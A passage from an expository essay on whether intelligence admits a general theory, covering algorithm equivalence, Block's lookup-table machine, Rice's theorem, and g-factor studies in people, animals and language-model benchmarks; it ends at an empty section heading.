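Gurevich objects that equations can leave out how a result is computed. For example, two short equations define xʸ. On the official reading of Moschovakis's theory, their meaning comes from filling in x⁰ for every x, then x¹ for every x, then x², without end. Someone who wants 3² would multiply 3 by 3, but the theory doesn't describe this. Gurevich prefers to treat an algorithm as a system that moves from state to state, described at whatever level of detail suits it. He has axioms for classical algorithms, which do a limited amount of work at each step, but he doubts that anyone can define algorithms in general. The notion keeps expanding, as number did when mathematicians added fractions, negative numbers and infinities.

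His axioms did not cover recursive methods such as merge sort until Börger and Schewe extended them in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*. The two camps may therefore end up covering mostly the same algorithms, though they still disagree about what sort of thing an algorithm is.

The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists. They start with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Another version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, which takes fewer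 steps. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is again 6.

Euclid described the version that uses repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually give, under his name, the version that uses division. These are different methods for a child who can subtract but not divide, but they may be the same for a mathematician who wants to extend the idea to polynomials. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

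They also show that small changes can add up. Blass, a mathematics professor, alphabetizes his students' exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the piles. This is merge sort if each pile has one paper, and insertion sort, which can need as many comparisons as bubble sort, if all the papers are in one pile. Making the piles slightly bigger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough of these changes turn one method into the other, as in the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had already stated the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

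This makes it awkward to define intelligence by its procedures, as McCarthy wanted to. The question of whether a crow and a chess engine "use the same algorithm" may have no answer until someone says why they are asking. After that, it can have a factual answer. For instance, the number of comparisons a method needs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### How much the machine matters

The number of steps needed to solve a problem also depends on the machine. A palindrome is a word that reads the same backwards, like "level". A Turing machine with one tape can check a 1,000-letter word by erasing the first letter, moving to the far end to compare it with the last, and then working back and forth until no letters are left. This takes about 250,000 steps. A machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape, rewind one tape, and read the two copies in opposite directions, which takes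 about 3,000 steps.

On a Turing machine with one ordinary tape, checking whether a word of length n is a palindrome takes time that grows at least as fast as n². Gurevich notes that the time still grows as n²/log n if the single tape is a two-dimensional grid, but only in proportion to n if the machine has two tapes. Since one-tape and two-tape machines compute the same functions, he concludes that a machine or programming language can compute everything computable and still be unable to express every algorithm.

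But the choice of machine has a limited effect on speed. A one-tape machine can imitate any two-tape machine in roughly the square of the number of steps. Computer scientists have found similar limits for many other designs, and a common thesis is that all reasonable machines can imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning a fixed power of the original time. "Reasonable" excludes, for example, a machine that can multiply numbers of any length in a single step. Such a machine could square a number repeatedly and, in a hundred steps, produce one with more digits than any real memory could hold.

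This makes possible a rough general theory of how many steps a computation takes. For an input of n = 100 symbols, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, one that takes n⁴ needs 100 million, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Changing the machine may turn the first figure into the second, but it won't reduce the third to a practical number. Quantum computers are the likely exception, because they could factor large numbers in polynomial time and no known method for ordinary computers can.

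If brains are reasonable machines, these laws apply to crows as well as chess engines. Neither can choose a plan of 100 moves by listing every possibility, even with only two options at each move. But the theory is too coarse to explain much about animals, because it ignores differences such as 3,000 steps versus 250,000, which could matter a great deal to a crow with a hawk overhead.

### Aunt Bertha and the toaster

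Greif, in *Invention, Intension and the Extension of the Computational Analogy*, thinks that comparisons between people and machines will have to be extensional, based on what each does rather than how. He points out that even analog, digital and quantum computers solve the same problem in different ways, so expecting a machine to work exactly as a person does is asking too much. He adds that Turing's original comparison between a clerk and a machine was also extensional.

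The best-known objection to defining intelligence only by what a system does comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines a machine that could pass this test for an hour.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers writes out every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far.

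The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that the man's brilliant moves are actually the grandmasters'.

Block accepts that an intelligent being need not work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up responses, doesn't count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say much about what kind of processing does.

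If Block is right, Legg and Hutter's score can rate an unintelligent machine highly, because it depends only on what a system does. The gigantic table of AIXI's moves in Leike and Hutter's proof is the kind of machine Block describes, and it scores nearly as high as AIXI.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, so its inner processes are irrelevant. This reply works only if something in the behaviour shows that the machine lacks intelligence. One candidate is that it has nothing to say once the hour is up, but Block anticipates this objection and says that the programmers could prepare a table for a test of any given length.

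A more promising reply is that the table could never exist. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends Turing's test against Block and cites another of his papers, which argues that no memorising machine can pass it. As a rough calculation, suppose the judge types 6,000 characters during the hour. Claude Shannon's classic estimate is that English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰⁰, different things the judge might plausibly type, and the table needs a reply to each. A disk with room for a trillion replies could cover only about the first 40 characters.

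This doesn't refute Block's point about the meaning of the word "intelligent", since he needs only a machine that we can imagine. But a theory of intelligence is mainly about things that can exist. A system that fits in a skull or a data centre and can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must be exploiting patterns in language and in the world, because it can't be looking up whole conversations. So a behavioural definition with a limit on size and time excludes Block's table without specifying the right procedure. The definition is no longer purely extensional, because size and speed are facts about the system itself.

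An example from Blass and colleagues makes it hard to draw Block's distinction in any other way. It can be recast as a guessing game in which a player asks six yes-or-no questions and each answer determines the next question, so 63 different questions could come up. A sensible player asks only six of them. Another player asks all 63 and looks up the pattern of answers in a table with 2⁶³ rows, about nine quintillion.

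A series of players lies between these two. The kth player asks the first k questions whatever the answers are, looks up those answers in a table of 2ᵏ rows, and continues sensibly from there. Each player differs from the next by a little bookkeeping. There may be no point at which following a method turns into looking up the answer, but the table doubles at every step, so a limit on size ends the series early.

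### Why behaviour can't be read off a program

Block's machine shows that good behaviour doesn't reveal the procedure behind it. Rice's theorem, which Majumdar applied to AGI, limits inference in the other direction, from a procedure to its behaviour. For example, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program doubles its input.

The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no program can always tell whether another will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program doubles its input. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, throws away the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if P stops and never gives an output if P runs forever. Using the checker on the new program would therefore tell us whether P stops, which is impossible to do for every P. Similar arguments work for any other property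 that some computable functions have and others lack.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so anyone can check whether a program has more than 100 lines. Particular programs can also still be analyzed. Engineers often prove that a program does what it should, usually because they wrote it with the proof in mind, but no single method works for every program.

Like Majumdar's agents, a language model that does a limited amount of work on a text of limited length is not subject to Rice's theorem, but testing it on every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ texts of just 100 fragments. To predict what a model will do without running it, one must find some special structure in the model, which is a reason to study one kind of system at a time. A general theory can still state laws about all programs, such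 as Rice's theorem.

### Does a rock run every program?

Some philosophers think there is never a plain fact about which program a physical object is running. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that steps through a fixed set of states.

Suppose the program alternates between state A and state B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because heat, light and gravity keep affecting it slightly differently. So we can label its condition during the first minute "A", the second minute "B", the third "A" and so on. Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the same states as the program. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program.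 He concluded that a physical process is a computation only relative to an observer who interprets it as one.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would have happened from other states and with other inputs. WordStar would have displayed a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, and nobody has shown that the wall would have done anything to match. He conceded that almost anything containing a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for very simple programs without inputs. He therefore also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, with the right causal connections between the parts. A program that keeps track of 1,000 bits then needs an object with 1,000 parts that influence one another exactly as the program specifies, and hardly any rock has such parts.

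Chalmers's answer seems right. Putnam and Searle choose the labels after the event, so the apparent computation comes entirely from the labels. In the same way, a stone at the foot of a hill looked like a powerful optimiser once someone decided that its goal was to lie in exactly that spot. Chalmers still allows one object to run several programs at once, so a description of the program in a crow's brain may not be unique. Measures based on behaviour are less exposed to the problem, because relabelling a crow's states doesn't change how hungry it is.

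### Wolfram's guess

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram also uses things like rocks and rivers to argue against a general notion of intelligence. He considers some abilities that might distinguish intelligence and finds them all in things nobody would call intelligent. A fluid that carves a lasting pattern in a solid surface has a kind of memory. A fluid flowing around a complicated object adapts to it, in the sense that it settles into a flow that wastes as little energy as possible. And any system that computes can be said to form abstract representations of its input. He guesses that every workable definition of intelligence will have to include specific details of human intelligence, and compares this with the difficulty of defining life.

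The guess rests on a more general view, that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple have equal computing power. His favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour depending on their neighbours' colours. One of them, Rule 110, needs only eight short instructions, yet Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if someone sets up the right starting row.

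Wolfram also argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding out what they will do takes as much work as running through every step. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following every orbit in between. Wolfram hasn't proved that his standard example, an automaton called Rule 30, is irreducible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

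Irreducibility would limit what a theory of intelligence could predict. If some formula gave a chess engine's moves with far less computation than the engine uses, programmers would put the formula in the engine. So a theory probably can't predict the best engines' moves with so little computation. But a general theory doesn't have to make such predictions. The theory of computation covers every program, including those whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

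Wolfram shows that no single ability he considers is enough for intelligence if any degree of it counts, but he doesn't show that the missing ingredient is human. A riverbed "remembers" past floods but can't use that memory to open a box of grubs, and this difference has nothing to do with people. His comparison with life supports both sides. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, yet the theory of natural selection applies to anything that copies itself with heritable variations that affect how well the copies do. Turing also began with a human, a clerk with a pencil, but he set aside details like eating and sleeping and arrived at a theory with nothing specifically human in it.

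### Universality as a model for rationality

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, draws nearly the opposite lesson from computation. She regards rationality as the rules by which a mind builds its models of the world, including its models of physics. We see the world only through our minds, and she thinks a Turing machine can do anything a mind can. A mathematical theory of rationality should therefore need nothing stronger than Turing machines, almost regardless of what physicists discover.

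Suppose shops sold a box that could always tell whether a program would stop, which no Turing machine can do. Kosoy argues that no series of computable tests could be relied on to bring our confidence close to certainty if the box worked and close to zero if it didn't. One critic replied that if the box passed every test the cleverest scientists could devise, they would be right to believe it worked. Both can be correct, because a belief can be reasonable even when no series of tests is guaranteed to expose a fake.

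If Kosoy is right, the machinery that a theory of rationality needs has an upper limit. That doesn't prove that a single theory exists below the limit, and she doubts that Solomonoff induction is the final version. Her work to find the right theory is part of the dispute over agent foundations, the search for mathematical principles that govern all agents.

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment writer, applies universality to minds more directly. He holds that general intelligence is a yes-or-no property, like being a universal machine. People have it, he argues, because they can keep combining ideas into new ones, which lets them model anything that can be modelled, as far as memory allows. His evidence is that people can work out why any animal does what it does, and that scientists haven't found anything they are fundamentally unable to understand. If minds were just collections of specialized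 tricks, he would expect octopuses to succeed in ways that baffle us.

One difficulty for Ruthenis is that very simple systems can be universal. Rule 110 is universal with only eight instructions, so if general intelligence were like this, fairly primitive neural networks might have passed the threshold decades ago. He answers that a mind must be universal in how it handles its own concepts, and that containing a universal component isn't enough. This is a better criterion, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that could be applied to an animal such as a crow.

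Another objection is that a true universal machine has unlimited memory and a person doesn't. If unlimited memory isn't required, people differ from other mammals and from language models only by degree. Even if there is a threshold, a system might cross it by steadily improving at many smaller abilities, without any sudden jump. His evidence from science is also weaker than it looks, because people might not notice what they can't understand.

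### Why definitions of intelligence haven't converged

Computability theory applies to every clerk and every laptop, even though it doesn't describe how they get their results. Similarly, a theory of intelligence that described only behaviour would not, for that reason alone, be limited to particular kinds of system, so showing that intelligence has no general theory requires some other argument.

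The definitions of computability proposed in the 1930s all turned out to describe the same class of functions, whereas the proposed measures of intelligence disagree about particular cases. Chollet's formula gives a language model that needed a vast library to learn a skill less credit than one that needed only a few books. Yudkowsky's count of bits gives the two models the same score if they achieve the same results. Changing the reference machine can even reverse the rankings that Legg and Hutter's formula produces.

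Researchers could still converge on a definition of intelligence. In 1928 the best candidate for a definition of computability had just failed, but eight years later the question was largely settled. Turing settled it by listing the essential features of what a clerk does when calculating, in terms that other logicians found hard to dispute. Nobody has produced a comparable list for intelligence, and Wolfram's examples show how easily a first attempt can count a river as intelligent.

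Intelligence also differs from computability in that it comes in degrees, whereas a function is either computable or not. This makes intelligence more like the time and memory a computation uses, which do depend on the machine. The theory of resource use is general because it ignores most details and describes only how resource use grows with the length of the input. A similar theory of intelligence would need a counterpart to input length, and the complexity of the environment is one candidate. Legg's bound, which ties a predictor's complexity to that of the sequences it can learn, already has this form, and changing the reference machine shifts it by only a constant. The theory of resource use doesn't determine which of two laptops is better, and laws like Legg's could likewise hold for every possible mind without determining whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess engine.

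## Do people, animals and machines show a single general ability?

An agent's score on one set of tasks would be easy to convert into its score on another if a few underlying numbers determined all its results. Psychologists have had a candidate for such a number since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. For example, someone who is good at finding the next shape in a series is more likely than average to have a large vocabulary. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test depends to some extent on a single ability, g (for general intelligence).

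*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that the letter *g* now stands for two things. One is a statistic that summarises a table of correlations. The other is a cause inside the head, such as the "mental energy" Spearman proposed. Hardly anyone disputes the statistic, but psychologists still argue about the cause.

### Five tests and one component

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that either score predicts the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that neither score helps predict the other. Suppose many people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5.

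Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise one could inflate the variance just by using bigger weights. In this example the best weights are equal. A plain sum of the scores has a variance of 5 (1 for each test) plus 20 × 0.3 (two for each of the ten pairs), or 11. The rule about weights divides this by 5, leaving 2.2. This number is the first eigenvalue, and it amounts to 44% of the total variance. The other four components have 0.7 each, or 14%. For n tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is:

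share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Researchers usually take the first component of a set of test scores as an estimate of g, or the general factor, if every test contributes positively to it. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in people's scores, and that it predicts school results, job performance and even health better than specific abilities do on their own.

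The first component's share of the variance is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Two tests that correlate at 0.3 give a first component of 65%, while five unrelated tests give components of 20% each. Even at 44%, g is not a good guide to any single result. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who beats 84% of the population on the first component still has nearly a one in five chance of scoring below average on any given test. One number is therefore far from enough to convert a person's scores exactly.

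### Thomson's thousand elements

Spearman's single ability, g, would explain the correlations in the example. If g accounts for 30% of the variance in each test, and the rest is luck and skill specific to that test, then every pair of tests correlates at 0.3.

But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small elements, and a person's strengths in them are unrelated. Each test draws on a random 300 elements, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests share on average 90 of their 300 elements, and their expected correlation is that fraction, again 0.3. Five such tests therefore give a first component with about 44% of the variance, just as Spearman's ability does, although all five share only two or three of the 1,000 elements.

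Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. As Burkart and colleagues describe the model, a child's abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. For instance, reading helps with arithmetic problems, and a better memory helps with both. In a simple version with five skills, each skill's final level is its own natural limit plus a tenth of the final level of each of the other four. A child with a limit of 10 for every skill reaches 16.7 in each. A child with a limit of 20 for vocabulary and 10 for the rest reaches 27.3 in vocabulary and 18.2 in the others. If children's limits for the five skills vary independently of one another and by the same amount, any two adult skills correlate at about 0.32.

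Three quite different minds therefore produce nearly the same table of correlations, and no analysis of that table alone can tell them apart. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two separate, varied batteries of tests, the g factors from the two batteries correlate highly. Defenders of a single ability can cite this as evidence that different sets of tests yield nearly the same g, but Thomson's model predicts it too. In that model, total scores on two batteries of 50 tests each would correlate at about 0.96, because each total samples nearly the whole mind. The same paper calls g a universal finding and its cause a mystery.

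### What a factor leaves out about one system

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, and it can appear without a single mechanism behind it. For example, people with long arms tend to have long legs and big feet, so an analysis of body measurements gives a strong first component. We could call this component size, but no single organ corresponds to it.

The general factor depends on the population tested, and it can vanish while the ability remains. A thousand copies of one chess engine, tested on a thousand positions, would all get the same results. With no variation in their scores, there would be no general factor, although the engine would play as well as ever. The factor can also be strong in a population that can do very little, provided those who are slightly better at one thing are slightly better at everything. Krakauer notes that in psychology "general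 intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

To say how general a single crow or program is, we need a different measure, one that doesn't depend on how others perform. It has to start from the difficulty of the tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying out candidates and checking them. One can then plot the fraction of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, then:

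spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

Three hypothetical crows try a set of puzzle boxes with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first crow opens every box up to 5 and none above. The second opens half the boxes at every level. The third fails on every box below 5 and opens every box above it.

| Crow | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens all the easier boxes | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
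| Opens half at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opens only the harder boxes | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

All three are equally capable, but the first is perfectly general and the third is an extreme specialist. An assistant that can do every simple task but no harder ones would also count as perfectly general.

This measure can show what a factor analysis misses. Among 496 people who each tried 23 pencil-and-paper-style mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some of them reliably solved the mazes up to a certain difficulty and failed above it. On a test that involved continuing series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions matched capable people in overall performance. But the programs were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed on easy series of other kinds.

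The result depends on how difficulty is measured, much as other measures depend on how tasks are weighted. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. If we rank tasks by how many people fail at them, the calculator appears brilliant but erratic, because it can multiply enormous numbers but can't name a colour. Defining difficulty by the number of computing steps avoids relying on human failures, but it still requires deciding which results are acceptable and which basic steps to count.

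### Mice, monkeys and birds

Most of the animal evidence comes from Spearman's method. Researchers give a group of animals several tasks and look for a first component to which all the tasks contribute positively. The standard battery for mice has five tasks: learning which signal precedes a shock, learning to avoid an unpleasant stimulus, finding a way through a maze, picking out an odour, and swimming to a platform using landmarks.

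Burkart and colleagues collected the results of dozens of such experiments. The table below gives some of them. Its last column gives the correlation that would produce the reported share if every pair of tasks correlated equally, calculated from the formula for the first component.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | First component | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
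| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Rhesus macaques, overlapping group | 53 | 3 | 62% | 0.43 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Bowerbirds, first group | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
| Bowerbirds, second group | 11 | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |

The macaques' 62% looks much more impressive than their 48%, but most of the difference comes from using three tasks instead of six.

Burkart and colleagues consider the evidence for general intelligence robust in rodents and less complete in primates and birds. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues are more sceptical in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (2020). They pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this relatively weak support and warn that component analysis can give spurious results.

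The two reviews disagree less about the data than about how to describe them. If five tasks all correlate at 0.185, the first component explains 35% of the variance, which is in the middle of the range that Burkart and colleagues report for rodents. The same effect sounds large as a percentage of variance and small as a correlation. The correlation is the better number to compare, because it doesn't depend on how many tasks the experimenters used.

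Imprecise tests would also lower the average. If luck accounts for half the variance in each test, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. Results from pheasants give some reason to suspect this. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, the birds' scores mostly correlated only weakly, even across similar tasks in which they had to learn which of two colours to choose. To find out whether memory and navigation are correlated in pheasants, researchers would first need to check how well a bird's score on a task predicts its score on another version of the same task.

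Small samples cause the opposite problem, because chance correlations inflate the first component. Krakauer shuffled the scores of nine language models on six tests 10,000 times to remove any real connection between the tests. In one shuffle in twenty, the first component still explained more than 48% of the variance. The 44% from eleven bowerbirds is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Whether a study finds g can also depend on its choice of tasks and statistics. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees a battery of physical and social problems and found two factors, with no sign of a single g. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly shortened version and found a g, which remained stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Herrmann's team found no g in 105 two-year-old children either. This would fit mutualism, in which the correlations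 develop as children grow, but Burkart and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because scores on some of the tasks hardly varied.

### Training mice and testing fish

Experiments that change an animal can identify causes better than correlations can. Curious mice tend to have a higher g, but curiosity doesn't appear to cause it. When Light and colleagues, whose work Burkart and colleagues summarise, exposed young mice to twelve unfamiliar environments, the mice explored more as adults, but their g was no higher than that of untreated mice. In a later experiment, the same group trained 29 mice to keep more things in mind at once, which raised their performance across the battery. The effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention, so attention appears to be one of the causes of the correlations between tasks in mice. This doesn't settle whether Spearman or Thomson was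 right, since attention could be either the general ability itself or one element that many tasks share.

If overlap between tasks is enough to produce a general factor, perhaps every brain has one. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, tested this idea on 80 wild female cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish and are unusually clever for fish. The fish had to reverse a choice they had learned, swim around a barrier to reach food, and choose between plates by the number of marks on them. They failed a fourth task, which involved hidden objects. The correlations between the first three tasks were all close to zero, and no component had positive contributions from all three.

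Aellen and colleagues conclude that g isn't an automatic result of how brains are built. They point out that using only three tasks made a false positive more likely, which makes their negative result more striking. Three unrelated tasks will all contribute positively to the first component one time in four by chance. But a correlation measured in 80 animals has a margin of error of about ±0.22, so the study could have missed a true correlation of 0.185 between any one of the three pairs of tasks, though it's less likely to have missed one in all three.

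This result is consistent with Thomson's explanation, because the amount of overlap can differ between brains. If each task draws on a random 5% of a fish's mental elements instead of 30%, the expected correlation is only 0.05. The experiment does count against the claim that substantial overlap is inevitable.

Researchers continue to find general factors in other animals. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report one in pigeons. Researchers have studied pigeons' brains closely, which may make it easier to look for the factor's causes. But it need not have the same cause as a general factor in people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that animals' scores depend mostly on learning by association, while people are more likely to work out rules. *Age-related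 effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it found in dogs as a statistical construct until other evidence connects it with general intelligence.

### Nineteen language models

Krakauer applied Spearman's method to machines, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) in place of mental tests. He gathered published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most combinations of model and benchmark had no score, but 19 models had results on all five of the following:

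- **MMLU:** multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects
- **GSM8K:** school arithmetic problems in words
- **MATH:** problems from mathematics competitions
- **HumanEval:** short computer programs to write
- **GPQA Diamond:** very hard science questions

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than in people. Krakauer also cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variance across 591 models.

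Some of this is because newer models are better at everything. Suppose half the models are old and average 20 points on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 80. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the correlation between the tests is still 0.9. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. The deviations from the lines still had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, and the first component's share fell only to 77%.

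He also analysed two shorter periods separately, using the same five benchmarks:

| Models | Number | First component |
|---|---|---|
| All, before removing the trend | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The fall from 92% to 77% is the main evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title. He attributes it to companies specialising their models, for instance in step-by-step reasoning or writing code. He argues that general improvement can't explain the fall because too little time passes within each period. This is reasonable for the second period, which lasts six months, but the first lasts thirteen. Scores on MATH were rising by about 34 points a year, so general improvement could easily have inflated the 92%. Average scores also rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second, which left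 the models less room to differ. And with only seven models in each group, a difference of this size may be noise.

The evidence for a second factor is weaker still. In the period after September 2024, the first component's share was only 64% and a second component became prominent, but this analysis had four models and four benchmarks, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. In every group large enough to test, the second component was no bigger than shuffled scores would produce.

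Krakauer also infers that models trade one skill for another, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24, once he removes the first component. But removing the component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. When the five tests contribute equally to it, as they nearly do here, each model's five leftover scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one test has to go with lower scores on the others. If the leftover scores also vary equally, the average correlation is exactly −0.25. We would therefore expect a value near −0.24 even if no model gave up one skill for another.

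Arithmetic fixes only the average leftover correlation, so individual pairs could still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond have a leftover correlation of +0.59, which suggests they share something beyond the general factor. This correlation was +0.92 within the first period but only +0.13 within the second, so it may not be a lasting feature of language models.

The choice of benchmarks affects the general factor. Adding a sixth test, a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, leaves nine of the 19 models with complete results, and the first component's share of the variance drops to 62%. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval is 0.04. Some of this change may come from losing ten models. The results also come from models that newer ones have overtaken. The highest scorers among the 19 are o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, released in September 2024 and January 2025, and developers of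 later models often don't report results on the older benchmarks. A benchmark can't contribute to a factor once nearly every model gets nearly everything right, because its scores no longer differ.

### Shared training or a shared ability?

Language models are much more alike than people are. As Krakauer notes, they learn from overlapping collections of text, and their makers know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on them. Companies also adopt one another's methods. A model trained with more computing power will usually be better at arithmetic, programming and science, because errors tend to fall as networks and their training data grow. If models differ mainly in how much their makers spent, their scores on different tests will be correlated, whether or not the skills being tested are related inside the model.

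Removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of spending, since a cheap small model and an expensive large one can come out in the same month. So the 77% is not an estimate of how much a single ability contributes, and nobody can calculate that contribution from the existing scores.

Thomson's explanation also fits language models well. All five benchmarks require a model to read a question in English, keep track of its details and produce an answer in the right form. A model that is bad at any of these will do badly on all five. If two benchmarks draw on mental elements that overlap by 80%, their expected correlation is 0.8 even without a general ability.

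Researchers can run experiments on models that they could never run on people. They could train many networks of the same size and design on equal amounts of text, varying only the mixture of subjects. If the correlations between scores on different tests largely disappeared, differences in size and spending had probably caused them. If the networks still differed mainly in being better or worse overall, there must be some other common cause.

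Researchers could also take copies of one AI model and give each copy extra training in a single skill, such as geometry. If geometry scores depend on a general ability plus a separate geometry skill, and the training improves only the separate skill, scores on other tests should not change. If Thomson's theory is right, scores should rise immediately on every test that shares elements with geometry, and most where the overlap is greatest. If mutualism is right, the gain should spread gradually as the model keeps learning other subjects, because its better geometry helps it learn them faster.

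Researchers could also disable parts of a network. If a single mechanism produces g, disabling it should lower every score, while under Thomson's model most parts should matter to some tests and not to others. The experiment would need careful controls, because something can be necessary for every test without being the source of general ability. Cutting the power, for example, would also lower every score.

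Even a clear answer for language models might not apply to anything else. Hernández-Orallo describes a task where an animal must choose the panel with fewer dots. Researchers have given versions of it to dolphins, sea lions, salamanders and many other species, so it is one of the few tests that very different minds can take. But even if skill at this task indicated general ability in dolphins, it would not in a simple counting program, just as repeating digits indicates ability in children but not in McCarthy's very limited computer.

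## Do all intelligent systems work on common principles?

A dolphin and a counting program can both choose the panel with fewer dots, but they may do it in quite different ways. A theory of mechanism would have to explain what their internal workings have in common.

### Hungry octopuses, money and jade

A general theory of intelligence can't be about neurons, because language models have none. In 1967 Putnam pointed out that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry even if their nervous systems have no physical state in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, which means that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state if it plays the same role in each, such as making the animal look for food.

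The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that a science can have laws about things that share no physical property. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, shells or entries in a bank's ledger, which have nothing physical in common. The law still holds, because it depends only on how people use money.

Jaegwon Kim, another philosopher, replied in 1992 with the example of jade. People use the name "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who has tested a thousand pieces of jadeite has learned nothing about nephrite, so there are no laws about jade as such. Kim argued that if a mental state has a quite different physical basis in each species, then each species needs its own psychology.

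Coins and shells are both money because they do the same job, while jadeite and nephrite are both called jade merely because they look alike. Intelligence is like money if all systems that do the job of intelligence well must have something in common, however they are built.

### Marr's three levels

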